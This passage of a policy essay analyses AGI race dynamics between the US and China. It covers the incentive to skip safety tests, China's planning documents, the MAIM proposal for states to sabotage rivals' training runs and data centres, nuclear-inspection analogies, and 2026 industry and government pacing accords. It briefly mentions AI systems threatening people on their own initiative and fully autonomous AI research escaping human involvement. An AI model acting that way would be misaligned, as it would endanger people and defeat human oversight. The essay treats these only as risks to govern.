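Brundage and Kreps both want rivals to be able to see what the others are doing, but they disagree about whether rivals in a hurry will allow it. The leading developers' secrecy supports Brundage's view so far, though a government that feared an attack might be more willing to open its data centres than a company with trade secrets to protect.

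### Does one winner take all?

"Whoever wins super intelligence wins," President Trump said at the White House on 29 September 2026, according to IANS. He added that there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place. The Wire China reports that the Biden administration had already restricted chip exports partly because it wanted to beat China to AGI. Trump's officials at first seemed more sceptical about AGI but continued to describe competition with China as a contest only one side could win.

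How much risk a competitor will take depends heavily on the gap between the prizes for first and second place. Suppose two equally matched rivals each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. One of them can raise its chance to 60 per cent by skipping safety tests, at an expected loss of 3 from accidents. The extra 10 percentage points are worth 10, so it skips the tests. Its rival has the same incentive, so both skip them and neither gains an advantage. If the winner instead gets 55 and the loser 45, the same 10 points are worth only 1, so both rivals do better to keep the tests.

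An undefined finish line makes the first case worse in one way, because the leader never knows when it has won and can relax. But a clearly defined line would also be dangerous, because the losing side would know when it had its last chance to attack.

Fearon doubts that winning this kind of race would bring as large an advantage as the racers assume. To dominate another nuclear power, a state with AGI would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would take thousands of uncertain steps, including finding every submarine and mobile launcher, and nobody could rehearse it in full. If it took 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the strike would succeed about 37 per cent of the time. The defender could lower those odds by using decoys or hiding weapons in the attacker's country. North Korea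 has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons already make it very dangerous to invade, and they would still do so if AGI made an attacker enormously richer.

This is a strong argument against expecting conquest, but Fearon leaves open what happens if AI systems threaten people on their own initiative. He also accepts that AI could help a state take less vital territory. A government that feared losing Taiwan, or feared that a rival would lose control of its AI, would still have reason to worry about who was ahead.

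Michael Mazarr of RAND makes another argument against a single finish line in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Discoveries would still have to be tested and factories built, so he expects no single moment to give one state mastery over the rest. Progress in 2026 was indeed uneven. Astra far outscored earlier models on ARC-AGI-3 but did worse than its predecessor on one test of office tasks. But the pace was hardly gradual. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, thought in February that superintelligence might be five years away and by September thought it could arrive within a year.

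If Mazarr is right, a country can come second and recover. RAND has published a similar argument that firms or countries that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they cope better with its accidents and disruption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens instead of trying to win the race or slow it. It attributes much of the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. That expectation can start a war even if it is false, so the president's remark matters whether or not he is right.

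The gradual progress Mazarr describes is different from the ambiguity Kreps describes, because a process can have no finish line and still be easy to observe, as economic growth is. Progress would be most dangerous if it were secret and each side believed it could suddenly become decisive.

### What China says it is racing towards

American officials often assume that China is heading for the same finish line. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which its legislature passed in March 2026, devotes part of one sentence to the subject. It calls for exploring ways to develop 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), usually translated as "AGI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But a newsletter article on Personal Learnings shows that the 2017 national AI plan used the same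 phrase in a passing reference to mathematical models and theories.

The phrase may not mean AGI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argues that "general-purpose AI" is often the better translation, and commenters in another exchange there conclude that the phrase is ambiguous. In Europe, "general-purpose AI" already covers fairly modest chatbots. An American official could misread a sentence about improving ordinary software as a commitment to overtake human intelligence, and a Chinese official could make the opposite mistake.

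Beijing's plans for spreading AI through the economy are much more concrete. Its "AI+" policy, set out in August 2025 in the *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), aims to integrate AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. Singer (2025) predicts in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* that this won't work. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* reports that panellists broadly agreed that China was not treating AI as a race centred on AGI.

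Other specialists disagree. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that China is pursuing AGI and widespread adoption together. It cites, among other evidence, a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, but a company's ambition is weak evidence of what the state has decided. The evidence from the five-year plan is mixed. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", while MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights its promise of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other technologies.

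China is competing hard, but its public documents don't show that it treats AGI as the end of a race. Those documents also can't rule out a secret programme. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which adoption matters as much as having the best model.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for preventing a dash to the finish. Dan Hendrycks later led the attempt to score AGI out of 100, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect any state to sabotage a rival's project if the rival seems about to dominate the world with superintelligence or lose control of it. The state might start by secretly spoiling training runs and go as far as attacking data centres. If every state expects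 this response, none should try to dominate the world this way. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state attacks first, because of what it thinks a rival is about to build. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack, which is usually easy to recognise.

A threat can restrain a rival only if the rival knows which actions would bring an attack and believes that avoiding them will keep it safe. If China threatened to sabotage any American project that reached "AGI", an American company could not tell whether its next model qualified. Chinese officials could not tell either, so they might attack a harmless project or wait until it was too late.

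In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree that "AGI" is a vacuous threshold for this purpose. They propose "intelligence recursion" instead, meaning AI research and development that runs without people. This is a better red line because it names the process they fear. But "fully autonomous" is hard to verify from abroad. Even Anthropic, with complete access to its own records, can only estimate how much of its research Claude leads, and a foreign spy would have much less information. A developer might also avoid crossing the line by keeping a few people to approve the results, as under the Sanders-Casar bill.

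Sabotage might also come too late. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, argues that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think most projections give months or years. If spies needed six weeks to confirm that recursion had begun and saboteurs needed two more to act, sabotage could stop a process that takes a year but not one that takes a month. For a faster process, Hendrycks and Khoja would set an earlier red line, backed by inspections. That would give states more time to respond but make them more likely to attack a project that was never going to produce superintelligence.

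Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise broader objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Mazarr describes their argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and the constant threat would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubt that a state would give up its project to avoid an attack, since it would lose the project either way.

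Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from the race itself. States already spy on each other's computer networks and prepare to disrupt them, and in the simplest game in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, each side sabotages the other even though no doctrine requires it. MAIM would add agreed steps, inspections and talks about red lines. Even a state that kept racing would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. This is a fair reply to critics who compare MAIM with a calm world, but it doesn't show that announcing the threat would make today's world calmer.

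They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have hinted that a destructive enough cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Domestic law restrains people with vague words like "reasonable". But everyone can see a national blackout, whereas an AI research team can cross a line without anyone outside noticing. And a court can decide what was reasonable and publish its reasons for others to follow, but no court decides when one great power may bomb another's data centre.

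Hendrycks and Khoja think that if talks fail, a rival can learn from the first acts of sabotage that it has gone too far. They also say that MAIM works even if the victim can't identify the attacker. But it is hard for sabotage to be both anonymous and a clear warning. An engineer whose training run keeps crashing may blame the software, and a company that suspects sabotage still has to work out who objected and to what.

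Writers also disagree about protecting AI projects from attack. Mazarr wants the United States to harden, hide and disperse its AI systems so that an attack would fail, and to promise formally not to attack China's. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if projects became immune to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on threatening missile attacks. Mazarr also wants each side to know more about what the other is doing, but hiding data centres would make that harder.

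Brundage would keep force as a last resort for extreme violations of agreed safety standards. A state would then be enforcing a rule its rival knew in advance, although someone would still have to establish that the rival had broken it.

### A finish line that inspectors can weigh

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with attempts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison is useful because nuclear inspectors have unusually good measures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

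In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 245 kilograms of uranium-235, or nearly ten significant quantities. The main disagreement was over what this stockpile implied about Iran's progress towards a weapon. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. In June Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could have one within a year or even a few months, and Israel attacked. Trump said Gabbard was wrong, and the United States also bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

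The weight of Iran's uranium wasn't enough to determine how close the country was to a bomb, because a bomb also requires further enrichment, a working design and a decision to build it. One official could measure that distance by the weeks needed for enrichment, and another by the years needed for a missile warhead. Intentions matter too. Nobody threatens to bomb Japan over the more than eight tonnes of plutonium it keeps on its own territory, which amount to over 1,000 significant quantities.

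A clear red line seems to have influenced Iran's behaviour earlier, though it left Iran another way to get closer to a weapon. In 2012 Netanyahu told the United Nations that Iran must not accumulate enough uranium enriched to 20 per cent to make one bomb after further processing, which is roughly 240 kilograms. Iran kept its stockpile below that amount, partly by converting some of it into a form for reactor fuel. But it also installed more centrifuges, which would let it enrich uranium faster later.

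AI is harder to judge than uranium enrichment in almost every respect. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its containers, but a trained model can be copied to another country without moving anything visible, and bombing a data centre doesn't destroy the copies. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has few civilian uses, while a better AI model has many. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so alike that inspectors would need extensive access to both sides' secrets.

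Training compute is the closest AI equivalent to a weight of uranium, since the largest chip clusters are expensive and fairly visible. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, while the physics of a bomb doesn't change.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

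The evaluators could become judges with good access to the evidence, which most schemes in this field lack. But the three steps don't set a level of capability or risk at which a company must slow down. An evaluator could report that a model was dangerous, and the company would still decide whether the danger was great enough to stop.

Amodei, Musk and four other technology leaders joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the process. These are more checks than the companies were required to have before. But Hindustan Times points out that the accord has no penalties and creates no legally enforceable safety thresholds. The auditors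 would judge whether a company's controls worked, not whether the company should stop. The companies made these safety promises at the same event where Trump made his remark about there being no second place in the race.

After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States and China also agreed to a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. Washington announced the agreement on 25 September. Neither government has announced a capability at which it would slow down AI development.

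| Initiative | Condition for slowing down | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps | None specified | Evaluators inside companies could, if someone gave them a standard |
| White House accord | None specified | Company teams, outside auditors and board committees judge the controls |
| US-China dialogue | None announced | Nobody named |

OpenAI tied its August slowdown to its own threshold for cyberattacks. Broader calls for restraint have so far produced better arrangements for monitoring AI than for stopping it.

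### Agreeing without a definition

Leaving out the condition may have made these agreements possible. Altman and Musk have fought in court, and both compete with Amodei, but all three could endorse pacing within days. If Amodei had proposed a limit on training compute or a maximum test score, each would have checked which of his own models it affected. People with very different timelines can also support outside evaluators, just as they can support if-then commitments.

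The United States and China didn't need to agree on a name for their talks. The American announcement called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported. The two governments have set aside a disagreement this way before. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan was part of China without saying that it agreed. Relations improved, although the disagreement over Taiwan remained.

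An incident channel can be useful without a definition of AGI. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials would need to explain quickly that it was an accident, and they could do so without deciding how intelligent the agents were. The two governments would have to agree on which incidents deserved a call, but an unnecessary call would waste only an hour.

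Each side will read a vague promise to stop in its own favour and may then accuse the other of cheating. Misunderstanding a vague threat of sabotage could start a war. Negotiators who can't agree on a threshold could instead agree on who will set it, what information that body will see and when it must decide. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a similar approach for military AI, in which a "cartel" of leading states and companies would set standards to make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. The accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly and write common standards, but they haven't set a deadline. Until they write a standard that limits what a company may build, each company can keep racing without breaking the agreement.
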